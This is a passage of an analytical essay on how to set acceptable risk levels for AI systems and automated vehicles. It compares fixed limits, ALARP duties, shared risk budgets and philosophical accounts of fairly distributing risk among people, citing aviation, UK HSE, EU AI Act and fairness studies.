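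Developers could publish both figures, along with the absolute risk. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about what drives the risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, and Mowshowitz praises the company for covering both absolute and marginal risk. He is less impressed by its August conclusion that its work passes a cost-benefit test, because he thinks a company can't be objective about that.

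Publishing more figures will not help if the threshold can change. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds when a release is waiting. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. Those changes may all have been improvements, but a fixed baseline gives less protection when the company can revise what it measures.

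Better information about competitors would reduce the guesswork. Amodei proposes that developers host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to employees', and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Evaluators embedded at several companies could compare safeguards that rivals would not show one another. They would need confidentiality rules, and a company could still refuse to let them in.

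Chen and Alaga also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This is the hardest fix, because under a post-AI baseline no company has a reason to act first. If every release has passed its own test, no developer has broken a rule, even if the total risk is far too high. A workable plan would have to specify the level of total risk that triggers action and what each developer must then do, perhaps under numerical limits that apply to all of them.

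In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic favours outside bodies that would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until such bodies have that power, each company will keep estimating the risk its rivals pose, and will give itself more freedom when its estimate is higher.

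## Fixed limits and the duty to reduce risk further

When companies measure their models against their rivals' models, each has to guess how dangerous the others are. A fixed limit removes the need to guess. The regulator drops R0, so R1 − R0 ≤ T becomes R1 ≤ T, and a product passes or fails on its absolute risk.

### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. Koessler and colleagues report that, under US rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

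Aircraft designers can use the limit without a comparison case because nobody would be 10 km up without the plane. All of the risk of a crash from control failure is therefore added risk.

But the number itself came from a comparison. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the plane's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion. A plane with 100 such failures, each at its limit, would have a catastrophe about every 1,140 years of flight, compared with every 114,155 years for a single failure. Regulators therefore based T on the risk of older planes, even though engineers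 no longer subtract that risk from anything.

### The duty between two limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses two limits with a band between them. The idea goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk from nuclear plants, and thought those levels should be based on public opinion. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the framework to other industries.

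HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

These limits also came from comparisons. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk people already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers it lenient for the oil and gas industry, where typical risks are lower. It would be far too lenient for an office that uses AI software, so risk reduction there would depend mostly on the ALARP duty.

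Under that duty, a company may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The hypothetical automated car kills 9 in 100,000 of its users a year, just under the public limit of 10. (The average human driver, at 15, would be over it.) Suppose a better sensor would cost $100 per car each year and prevent a quarter of the 720 deaths. For 8 million cars, that is $800 million to save 180 lives, or about $4.4 million per life. If the government values preventing a death at $3 million, the sensor fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must pay up to $9 million per life, so it has to fit the sensor. It could still refuse a measure that cost $40 million per life.

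Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, note that some regulators demand a larger disproportion when the risk is greater. They think this suits AI because some of its possible harms are unlikely but very severe.

The ALARP duty involves comparing a product only with a safer version of itself, so a company can't satisfy it by showing that its product is less dangerous than lightning, bad drivers or a careless competitor's product. The duty also becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper, whereas a fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once the company has met it.

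The drawback is that someone has to judge each case. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages too much caution and stifles innovation. Behrens and Özcan describe how operators in Britain's nuclear industry write a safety case for each plant, which the regulator then reviews. A regulator would struggle to review safety cases for thousands of AI products. HSE also only expects companies to consider hazards that are a "reasonably foreseeable cause of harm", and experts disagree about whether some of the worst dangers from AI qualify.

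Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, used by British regulators for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, used by Swiss regulators for fixed installations and tunnels. Few regulators seem to have based their limits on a systematic study of costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied them from other industries or countries, so a fixed limit for AI set in the usual way will include a baseline chosen for another industry or country.

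### Risk thresholds for AI companies

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies set limits of their own, in terms of probability and harm. Their example is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. In symbols:

P(damage of X with the system) − P(damage of X without it) ≤ Y

If criminals already have a 2% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a single attack, and Y is 0.1, the company may release a system that raises the chance to at most 2.1%.

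A company can use such a limit directly, as the deployment rule for each release, or indirectly, to decide which AI abilities should trigger safeguards. The indirect use requires a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose the risk model shows that risk would exceed the limit once an AI system raised novices' success rate at some laboratory task by 15 percentage points. The company then sets its *capability threshold* at 15 points and tests whether each system reaches it, which is much easier than estimating the probability of an attack every time.

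Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect use for now, supplemented by direct use. In both cases they want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A company that crosses a threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not stop automatically.

This caution weakens the proposal somewhat. One of the best reasons for a limit is that a company has to choose it in advance, so it can't look at a risk estimate and then decide that this much risk is fine. A company that treats the limit as one consideration among several can still do that. But a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning the steps of a biological attack to different assessors, so that no assessor can steer the final estimate.

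As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, companies without a stated limit still decide how much risk is acceptable through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders then find that decision hard to examine.

### Why harm from AI needs a comparison case

The formula contains the word "increase", so it still depends on R0. A limit on the harm that AI causes also needs a baseline, even if it doesn't mention an increase. Campos and colleagues give the example of a yearly limit of 10% on the chance that a language model "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure". Applying this limit requires comparing what the attacker did with what they could have done without the model. If the attacker would have succeeded with older tools, the model was involved in the damage but didn't enable it.

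Suppose that criminals who use AI cause $3 billion of damage in a year, and that they would have caused $2.5 billion of it without AI. Under a limit of $1 billion, AI fails if the regulator counts all the damage from crimes that involved it, but passes if the regulator counts only the extra $0.5 billion. Aviation avoids this problem because the damage from a plane crash would not have happened without the flight.

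Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show what the comparison requires. For each kind of attack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each, or $80 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would lead to 20% more attempts if anyone could use it, and that 12% of the extra attempts would succeed. That adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Across ten kinds of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

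The amount depends heavily on who can use the model:

| Access to the model | Added harm a year, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
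| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Close to zero |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the baseline. Anterola and colleagues put the total harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of victims with figures for security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so a regulator that relied on complaints would miss much of the harm. The $500 billion estimate dates from early 2026, so it probably includes some AI-assisted crime and is not strictly a no-AI figure.

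For comparison, Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion property damage threshold in California's SB 53. They warn that the comparison is rough because the law applies this figure to a single incident, not to a year's total.

A regulator could not check the result by measuring all cybercrime and subtracting the baseline, because a 1% error in the $500 billion baseline is $5 billion, five times the yardstick, and the true uncertainty is far larger. Anterola and colleagues avoid that subtraction by estimating the extra attacks directly. A 1% error in the baseline then changes their answer by 1%, or about $0.7 billion. But their answer depends on the assumed number of extra attempts, which nobody has measured. They acknowledge this and describe their inputs as illustrations.

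Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too low. It applies the higher success rate only to the extra password thieves, not to the existing ones. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, the estimate would rise by another $16 billion.

Defence matters more. A model that finds software flaws for criminals can also find them for the people who fix software, and the calculation sets this benefit to zero. Anterola and colleagues test a case where better defences cancel all the added harm from common crimes such as password theft, and find that $18.25 billion of added harm would remain. But better defences would also stop some crimes committed without AI. If they cut ordinary cybercrime by 14%, that benefit would outweigh the entire $67.9 billion. The calculation is good evidence that attackers could do a great deal of extra damage with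 an unrestricted model, but it can't establish that total cybercrime would rise.

The limit that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network at a rate above zero within a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had managed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and in 6 of 10 in a later one. An auditor can check such a threshold without knowing anything about worldwide crime. But the threshold only determines when to add safeguards, so the harm calculation is still needed to judge how strong they should be.

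They found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit for biological weapons. They propose a limit for AI that speeds up AI research: five times the earlier rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. By their measure, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline. They insist that the baseline period stay fixed, because if companies kept updating it, a steady acceleration might never count as a break from the trend.

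### "Judged to be acceptable" in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risk from high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, but sets no numerical limit. Under Article 9 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, a company must manage risk so that what remains "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This is stricter in form than the railway rule GAMAB, which allows one hazard to grow if another shrinks by at least as much.

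Article 9 doesn't specify a baseline for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants, an average recruiter rejects 10% and a careful one rejects 4%. The company could compare the software with the average recruiter and call the risk acceptable, while a rejected applicant could compare it with the careful one and call the risk unacceptable. The company must test the software against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it can't choose the threshold after seeing the result, but it can still choose a lenient one beforehand.

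*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that neither the European Commission's impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. The paper warns of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever method makes their systems look safe.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised an earlier draft, in which the Commission wanted companies to reduce risk "as far as possible". A company can always add one more safeguard, so this standard gives it no point at which to stop. Applied literally to driving, the same standard would require everyone to drive at 5 km/h.

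In 2010 the Commission objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, and the revised version left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The strict wording had encouraged companies to hide that they were still weighing cost against risk.

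Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued instead for *reasonableness*, as courts use it in negligence cases. A judge considers how probable the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost and how much less useful it would make the activity. They wanted doubts resolved on the side of caution, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, because companies would have an interest in weighing these factors in their own favour. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

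The final Act can be read as leaving room for the reasonableness test. It replaces "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", which on its own would still ignore cost. But it also limits the duty to risks that a company can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and calls for an "appropriate balance" in the measures. It omits two European Parliament proposals that Fraser and Bello y Villarino had welcomed: that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable, and that experts and outside stakeholders take part where relevant.

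The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, keeps the wording of Article 9 but postpones the duties for high-risk systems. It also allows exemptions from parts of Article 9 for products covered by other EU safety laws that provide at least as much protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these exemptions.

A reasonableness test determines when a company may stop adding safeguards, but it is less help in deciding whether the remaining risk is too high. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that a system can be as safe as its maker can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous for its benefits. Judging whether it is too dangerous requires a baseline for comparison, even if that is only the world in which nobody uses the system.

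### One risk budget for all developers

A fixed limit for each company doesn't limit total risk, which grows with the number of companies. Campos and colleagues define a *risk tolerance* as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and think regulators should set it through a democratic process. If the limit is an aggregate, developers have to share it.

Suppose a regulator caps the total yearly chance of catastrophe at 10 in 100,000 and divides it equally among four developers, so each gets 2.5 in 100,000. If one developer needs 4 for an especially useful model and the others need 2, 2 and 1, the equal split blocks that model even though the total would be only 9.

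The same problem arises when robots move through a shared space. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) describes a program that divides one ceiling on total risk among several robots. The program can start with equal shares, then transfer risk from robots that have some to spare to robots that can't find a route without more. Alternatively, it can treat risk as a traded good and adjust the price until total demand is within the ceiling.

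Either method would let the useful model go ahead. But the robots have one designer, who wants them all to arrive, whereas AI developers compete with each other. A company that doesn't need its full share of the risk might refuse to give up the rest, or claim to need more than it does. Equal shares would encourage a large company to split itself in two. Shares based on current risk would reward whichever company had been most careless, and a market would favour the richest companies, whose models may not be the most useful.

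A market in risk also has a measurement problem that a market in pollution largely avoids. An inspector can measure the sulphur coming out of a chimney, but the chance that a model causes a catastrophe has to be estimated. A company that could sell its unused share would profit from lowering that estimate, whether or not the risk itself had fallen. Trading would be safe only if someone independent made the estimates.

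The regulator must also decide whether a low risk of one kind may offset a high risk of another. The US space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. Koessler and colleagues report that it moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which simplified licensing. The drawback is that a launch can now have a toxic risk of 80 in a million if the other two risks are small. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risk of an AI system, divides a risk budget among the system's data, hardware and models. It includes the same warning that a total within the ceiling can hide a part that exceeds its own limit.

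Adding up the shares gives the right total only if the risks are separate. When an attacker combines two companies' models, the regulator has to decide which company's share the extra risk counts against.

Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation. An AI risk budget would need an agency with similar power over every developer, but no government has that power over foreign companies. If a country wanted to keep the total risk at 10 in 100,000 and foreign developers already accounted for 8, it could allow its own developers only 2. It would also have to estimate the foreign risk, though a fixed limit was supposed to make such guesses about rivals unnecessary.

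## How added risk is distributed among people

A regulator who has divided a risk budget among companies still hasn't decided which people will bear the risk. For example, a country of ten million people might have two AI systems. One manages the national water supply and exposes everyone to a one in a million chance of death each year. The other runs a chemical plant and exposes only the 1,000 people in the village beside it, who each face a one in 100 chance of death each year. Both systems cause ten expected deaths a year and add an average risk of one in a million per inhabitant.

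A limit on total deaths or average risk would treat these systems the same, yet a villager who lives beside the plant for 30 years has a 26% chance of dying from it. A cap on individual risk, such as Britain's 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, would rule out the plant. But a cap doesn't restrict risks below it, and van Lier and colleagues point out that even a low risk can be unfair if workers or vulnerable users bear all of it.

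Suppose also that each system saves every inhabitant $20 a year, or $200 million in total, and that the government again values preventing a death at $3 million.

### Adding everything up

A cost-benefit analyst counts the ten deaths as a cost of $30 million and approves both systems because each has a net gain of $170 million. The analyst also approves a universal switch to the hypothetical automated car because it saves 480 lives a year, even though annual deaths among careful drivers rise by 150.

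Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this method adds up gains and losses as if it didn't matter whose they were. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. The only competent repairman can fix it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him. Many readers will still favour sending him, because ten expected deaths is a lot to accept to spare one man. But most of them will feel that he has a complaint, which a comparison of expected deaths leaves out.

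The analyst can answer that a government makes thousands of such decisions, and that nearly everyone will gain overall if it always picks the option with the larger net gain. Hansson accepts part of this argument. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. But each person's gains and losses even out only if the losses fall on different people each time. Companies tend to put dangerous plants where land is cheap, so the same villagers may lose repeatedly.

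### A system that works to each person's advantage

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what can override it. One possible answer is a benefit to the exposed person that outweighs the risk. Requiring such a benefit would protect the villagers, but it would also ban traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip.

Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. Drivers may endanger one another because each benefits from being allowed to drive, which is close to Fletcher's idea of reciprocity. People can also exchange different risks, as when the neighbours of one factory use only the products of a second, whose neighbours use the products of the first. His last amendment deals with a society in which a protected class does the safe work and a lower class does the dangerous work, in return for a life only slightly better than its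 members would have outside society. Both classes benefit from that system, but the benefits are unfairly shared. Hansson's final rule permits exposing a person to risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The water system passes because, at $3 million per death, each inhabitant bears a risk valued at $3 a year and saves $20. A villager beside the plant bears a risk valued at $30,000 for the same $20, and it is hard to imagine what risks the rest of the country could take for the villagers' benefit that would make this fair. The automated car is a closer case. A careful driver's extra risk of 3 in 100,000 is valued at $90 a year, and the time freed from driving could easily be worth more than that. It is less clear whether this is a fair share, because a dangerous driver gets the same free time plus extra safety valued at $630.

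Hansson's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear where a "system" ends. The plant's owner could say that the villagers' hospital and electricity also come from an industrial economy that needs such plants. If the system is wide enough, almost any risk works to almost everyone's advantage, and only the requirement that the system be "equitable" can rule a risk out. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't define "equitable". Even so, the rule requires the owner to justify exposing these villagers in particular, and an owner who could have built in an empty valley has no good justification. A cost-benefit analyst would ask only whether the risk is worth taking.

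### Prospects beforehand

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism forbids an action if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection outweighs any number of weaker ones, so one death outweighs any number of mild headaches.

Contractualists disagree about when to measure an objection. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out the main argument for this view, which comes from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg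 is worth 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child. Anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it. Frick concludes that doctors who choose it for all of them can justify the choice to each. They could not do so if they knew in advance which 1,000 children it would fail to save.

The water system passes this test and the plant fails it, as under Hansson's rule. With the automated car, careful drivers can object that a universal switch adds 3 in 100,000 to their yearly risk. Dangerous drivers can object that keeping the car off the market leaves their yearly risk 21 in 100,000 higher than it would be with the car. Ex ante contractualists give priority to the larger objection, so they would approve the switch, which the no-worse-off rule forbids. They would prefer to give the car only to dangerous drivers, since then neither group would have a safety complaint.

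Rüger's main objection to ex ante contractualism is that its verdict can depend on what people don't know. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A rescuer must choose between letting him shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, and letting him shoot at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly disfigured by broken glass. If the rescuer can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that she must be saved. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. On Rüger's numbers, each then has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 out of 10, against 9.52). An ex ante contractualist would therefore have to let the person inside die, even though the only difference is that nobody can see who it is.

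The same problem arises when a company has never tested whether its AI system fails more often for some group, because it can then truthfully say that, as far as it knows, everyone faces the same risk. Frick would excuse that ignorance only if finding out would cost more than anyone could fairly expect the company to spend, and testing a camera system on pictures of different people is cheap. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a version that discounts each complaint by the objective risk instead of the risk estimated from what people know, so failing to test would not help the company.

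Ex ante contractualism also has trouble with large numbers of people. Suppose a mine can spend its money on rescuing one trapped miner, Jones, or on cutting the risk of death for 100 colleagues from 3% to 1%, which would save two expected lives. Frick would rescue Jones, because his claim to escape certain death is stronger than any one colleague's claim to a cut of two percentage points. With 1,000 colleagues, the safety work would save 20 expected lives, but the theory would still favor Jones. Frick accepts that at some number this becomes unacceptable, and would then count the total loss of life as a separate consideration. Rüger doubts that the theory is worth much if it has to fall back on adding up losses across people, the method it was meant to replace.

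### Outcomes, and the veto problem

*Ex post* contractualists measure people's objections by what ends up happening to them. Each of the two systems is almost certain to kill someone (the chance is above 99.99%), and dying is grounds for a far stronger objection than losing $20 a year. *Ex post* contractualists would therefore reject both the water system and the plant, so their view, like cost-benefit analysis, doesn't distinguish between the two.

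Contractualists can approve the automated car, because people die whichever way the regulator decides. Endörfer (2025) explains the reasoning with ambulances in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. If letting ambulances speed kills one pedestrian but saves two patients, the pedestrian's objection balances one patient's, and the second patient's objection breaks the tie in favor of speeding. By the same reasoning, 720 road deaths are better than 1,200.

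When a ban would kill no one, the view looks impossibly strict. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, and each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being hit by falling debris, so some of them will be hit. If the debris kills them, no traveller would lose as much from a ban on flying, so on this view flying must stop, and so must much of ordinary life. Hansson similarly argues that requiring everyone's actual consent would produce "a society of stalemates", because people could all veto one another's cars and coal fires.

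Endörfer replies that the veto applies only when a death is foreseeable, so it doesn't block activities that endanger few people. He puts the threshold at about the point where each of *n* people faces a risk of 1 in *n*, and treats harm to somebody as nearly certain at that point, though the chance is only 63%. A chatbot with a billion users would reach the threshold at a risk of one in a billion each, so the threshold does little to loosen the veto for AI. Endörfer also thinks paying victims can remove the veto for injuries, but not for deaths. He accepts that the veto is still strict, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over homes.

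The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism offers a more promising answer, which is to judge broad principles instead of single activities. Jeb gains nothing from aviation, but he gains from living in a society that lets people follow their own values, as the Amish do, even when this puts others at a small risk. A general freedom to impose risks of one in a million may well be worth having for everyone, but a general freedom to impose risks of one in 100 on the neighbours would not be. This answer avoids the ban on ordinary life and separates the water system from the plant, but it does so by going back to people's prospects.

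### Priority to the worst off

On a *priority view*, a person's gains and losses matter more the worse off that person is. The number of people affected also matters, unlike in contractualism. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which proponents of a priority view have to settle.

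Suppose the country can afford one improvement. A filter at the plant would halve the villagers' risk and save five lives a year. An upgrade to the water system would cut everyone's risk from 1 in a million to 0.3 in a million and save seven. The upgrade is better if all lives count equally, but if each villager's life has a weight of 1.5 because their prospects are worse, the filter is better, with a score of 7.5 to 7.

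Supporters of priority face the same choice between prospects and outcomes as contractualists. If they measure prospects, the villagers are much worse off than anyone else, so the plant is worse than the water system. If they measure outcomes, ten people die with either system, so the two are equally bad unless the villagers were already poorer or sicker. In the automated car case, dangerous drivers have the worst prospects, so measuring prospects makes the case for a universal switch stronger than the 480 lives alone would. That will seem perverse to anyone who thinks these drivers are in danger because they choose to speed. A supporter could give extra weight only to disadvantages that people didn't bring on themselves, but then someone has to judge how much of each driver's risk is their own fault.

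A more basic objection is that the weight is arbitrary and leads to more deaths, since a regulator who uses 1.5 lets seven people die to save five. But counting every life equally means using a weight of 1, and that weight needs a defence too. A modest weight also limits the number of extra deaths, since the water upgrade would beat the filter if it saved eight lives instead of seven. Extra protection for people already in danger is at least easier to defend than the relative reading of minimal risk, which lets researchers expose them to more risk.

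### Rules for groups of road users

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert group's report to the European Commission, applied ideas of this kind to driving. Koopman and Widen (2024) summarise two of its twenty recommendations in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. One is that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. The other is that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, which might mean giving cyclists more room than human drivers do.

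The ban on increased harm applies the no-worse-off rule to groups instead of individuals, so the result depends on how the regulator defines the groups. The invented car passes if all drivers count as one group, but fails if careful drivers count as a separate group.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that automated vehicles should have to be safer than human drivers overall and, as a separate requirement, avoid shifting risk from one group of people to another. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. They also describe a transfer of risk over time, in which a company exposes today's road users to an immature system so that the system will be safer for future road users.

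Koopman's later essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* uses the term *risk hot spots* for patterns of incidents that share an identified characteristic, such as crashes near emergency crews or in floodwater. In one of its hypothetical examples, automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. In another, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples.

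Koopman mainly predicts that the public would not tolerate such results. He is probably right, but public anger doesn't prove that a policy is wrong. The stronger objection is that far fewer children die this way today, so the cars would make adults safer but children less safe.

A hot spot can arise without any transfer of risk. Koopman and Widen also imagine that pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and that every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer than before, and no group need be worse off. The manufacturer has still failed to fix a fault it could have fixed, which the ALARP duty already covers. A regulator who finds a hot spot should therefore check whether the group's risk has risen, and separately whether the manufacturer could remove the fault at a reasonable cost.

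Koopman rejects combining these concerns into one weighted score, because a large gain for passengers could outweigh a loss to pedestrians. He would require a vehicle to meet several criteria at once, including "no substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic". The word "substantive" allows small increases, which matters a great deal when a regulator applies the rule.

### Unequal errors

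Some pedestrian detectors work less well for some groups of people. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested detectors on street images and found them roughly five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that the detection rate was about 20 points lower for children than for adults and about 7.5 points lower for people with darker skin. Their revised and expanded study still found a gap of about 20 points for children, and age was the main problem.

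The evidence is therefore stronger for age than for skin tone. A gap for children is also to be expected, since they take up less of the image. But these were research programs using camera images, and many robotaxis also use lidar and radar, which measure distance and depend much less on a person's appearance. So the results don't show that any robotaxi hits more children than human drivers do.

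To tell whether automated cars transfer risk from one group to another, a regulator has to compare each group's risk with the same group's risk under human driving. Unequal error rates alone do not prove a transfer. Suppose human drivers fail to notice 4 in 1,000 children and 2 in 1,000 adults, while an automated car misses 3 in 1,000 children and 1 in 1,000 adults. The car's errors are more unequal, at three to one instead of two to one, but both groups are safer.

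Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

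Compared with offering no extra care, the programme may have harmed nobody, but Black patients got less of the benefit than they should have. That would violate Hansson's requirement of a fair share, but not a rule that only forbids increasing harm to any group.

### The smaller the group, the weaker the evidence

The rule against harming any group is harder to verify for smaller groups. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one road death per 74 million miles. An automated fleet with the same rate would average three deaths over 222 million miles and would have a 5% chance of having none. Driving that far without a death is therefore fairly good evidence that a fleet's rate is no worse. The next table shows the same test for smaller groups, using invented shares of all deaths.

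| Group | Share of road deaths | Miles needed without a death in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All road users | 100% | 222 million |
| Pedestrians | 20% | 1.1 billion |
| Child pedestrians | 1% | 22 billion |
| Child pedestrians with darker skin | 0.25% | 89 billion |

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are enough for only the first row. Injuries are more common than deaths, but their counts also quickly become small when divided among groups of people. For example, the insurance institute based its estimate of Waymo's crash rate with cyclists on only three crashes.

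Small groups also produce false alarms. Suppose a car is 20% safer for everyone, so that a group with five expected deaths a year under human driving now has four. By chance alone, that group will have more than five deaths in about 21% of years. With ten such groups, at least one will appear worse off in 91% of years. The combined total for all ten groups, with 40 expected deaths instead of 50, will exceed 50 in only about 5% of years. A strict rule applied to yearly counts for many small groups would ban almost any car, including one that made every group safer.

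Fairness tests of hiring software have the same problem with uncertainty. Under a common American test, a tool looks unfair if its selection rate for one group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If it picks 47 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the ratio is 85% and the tool passes. But with so few applicants, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 58% to 125%. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

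A regulator can reduce the problem by naming in advance the groups that are especially vulnerable or that the technology has a known reason to fail. Children on foot meet both criteria. Controlled tests can then supply evidence that data on road deaths can't. A laboratory needs only about 430 independent trials per group to tell a 95% detection rate from a 90% one, and it could run them with dummies of different sizes and colours. But a missed detection doesn't always lead to a collision, since a car that misses someone in one image may detect them in the next and still have time to stop. Track tests, where the car has to brake for the dummy, come closer to measuring the actual risk.

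## Consent, information and compensation for those who are harmed

Track tests can show that an automated car endangers children more than adults, but not whether it is acceptable for the company to impose that risk on them. Van Lier and colleagues think this depends partly on who has the power to accept the remaining risk and who can get redress. Someone who agreed to a risk, or whom the company will compensate for an injury, seems to have a weaker complaint than someone who had no choice and will get no compensation.

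### Users and bystanders

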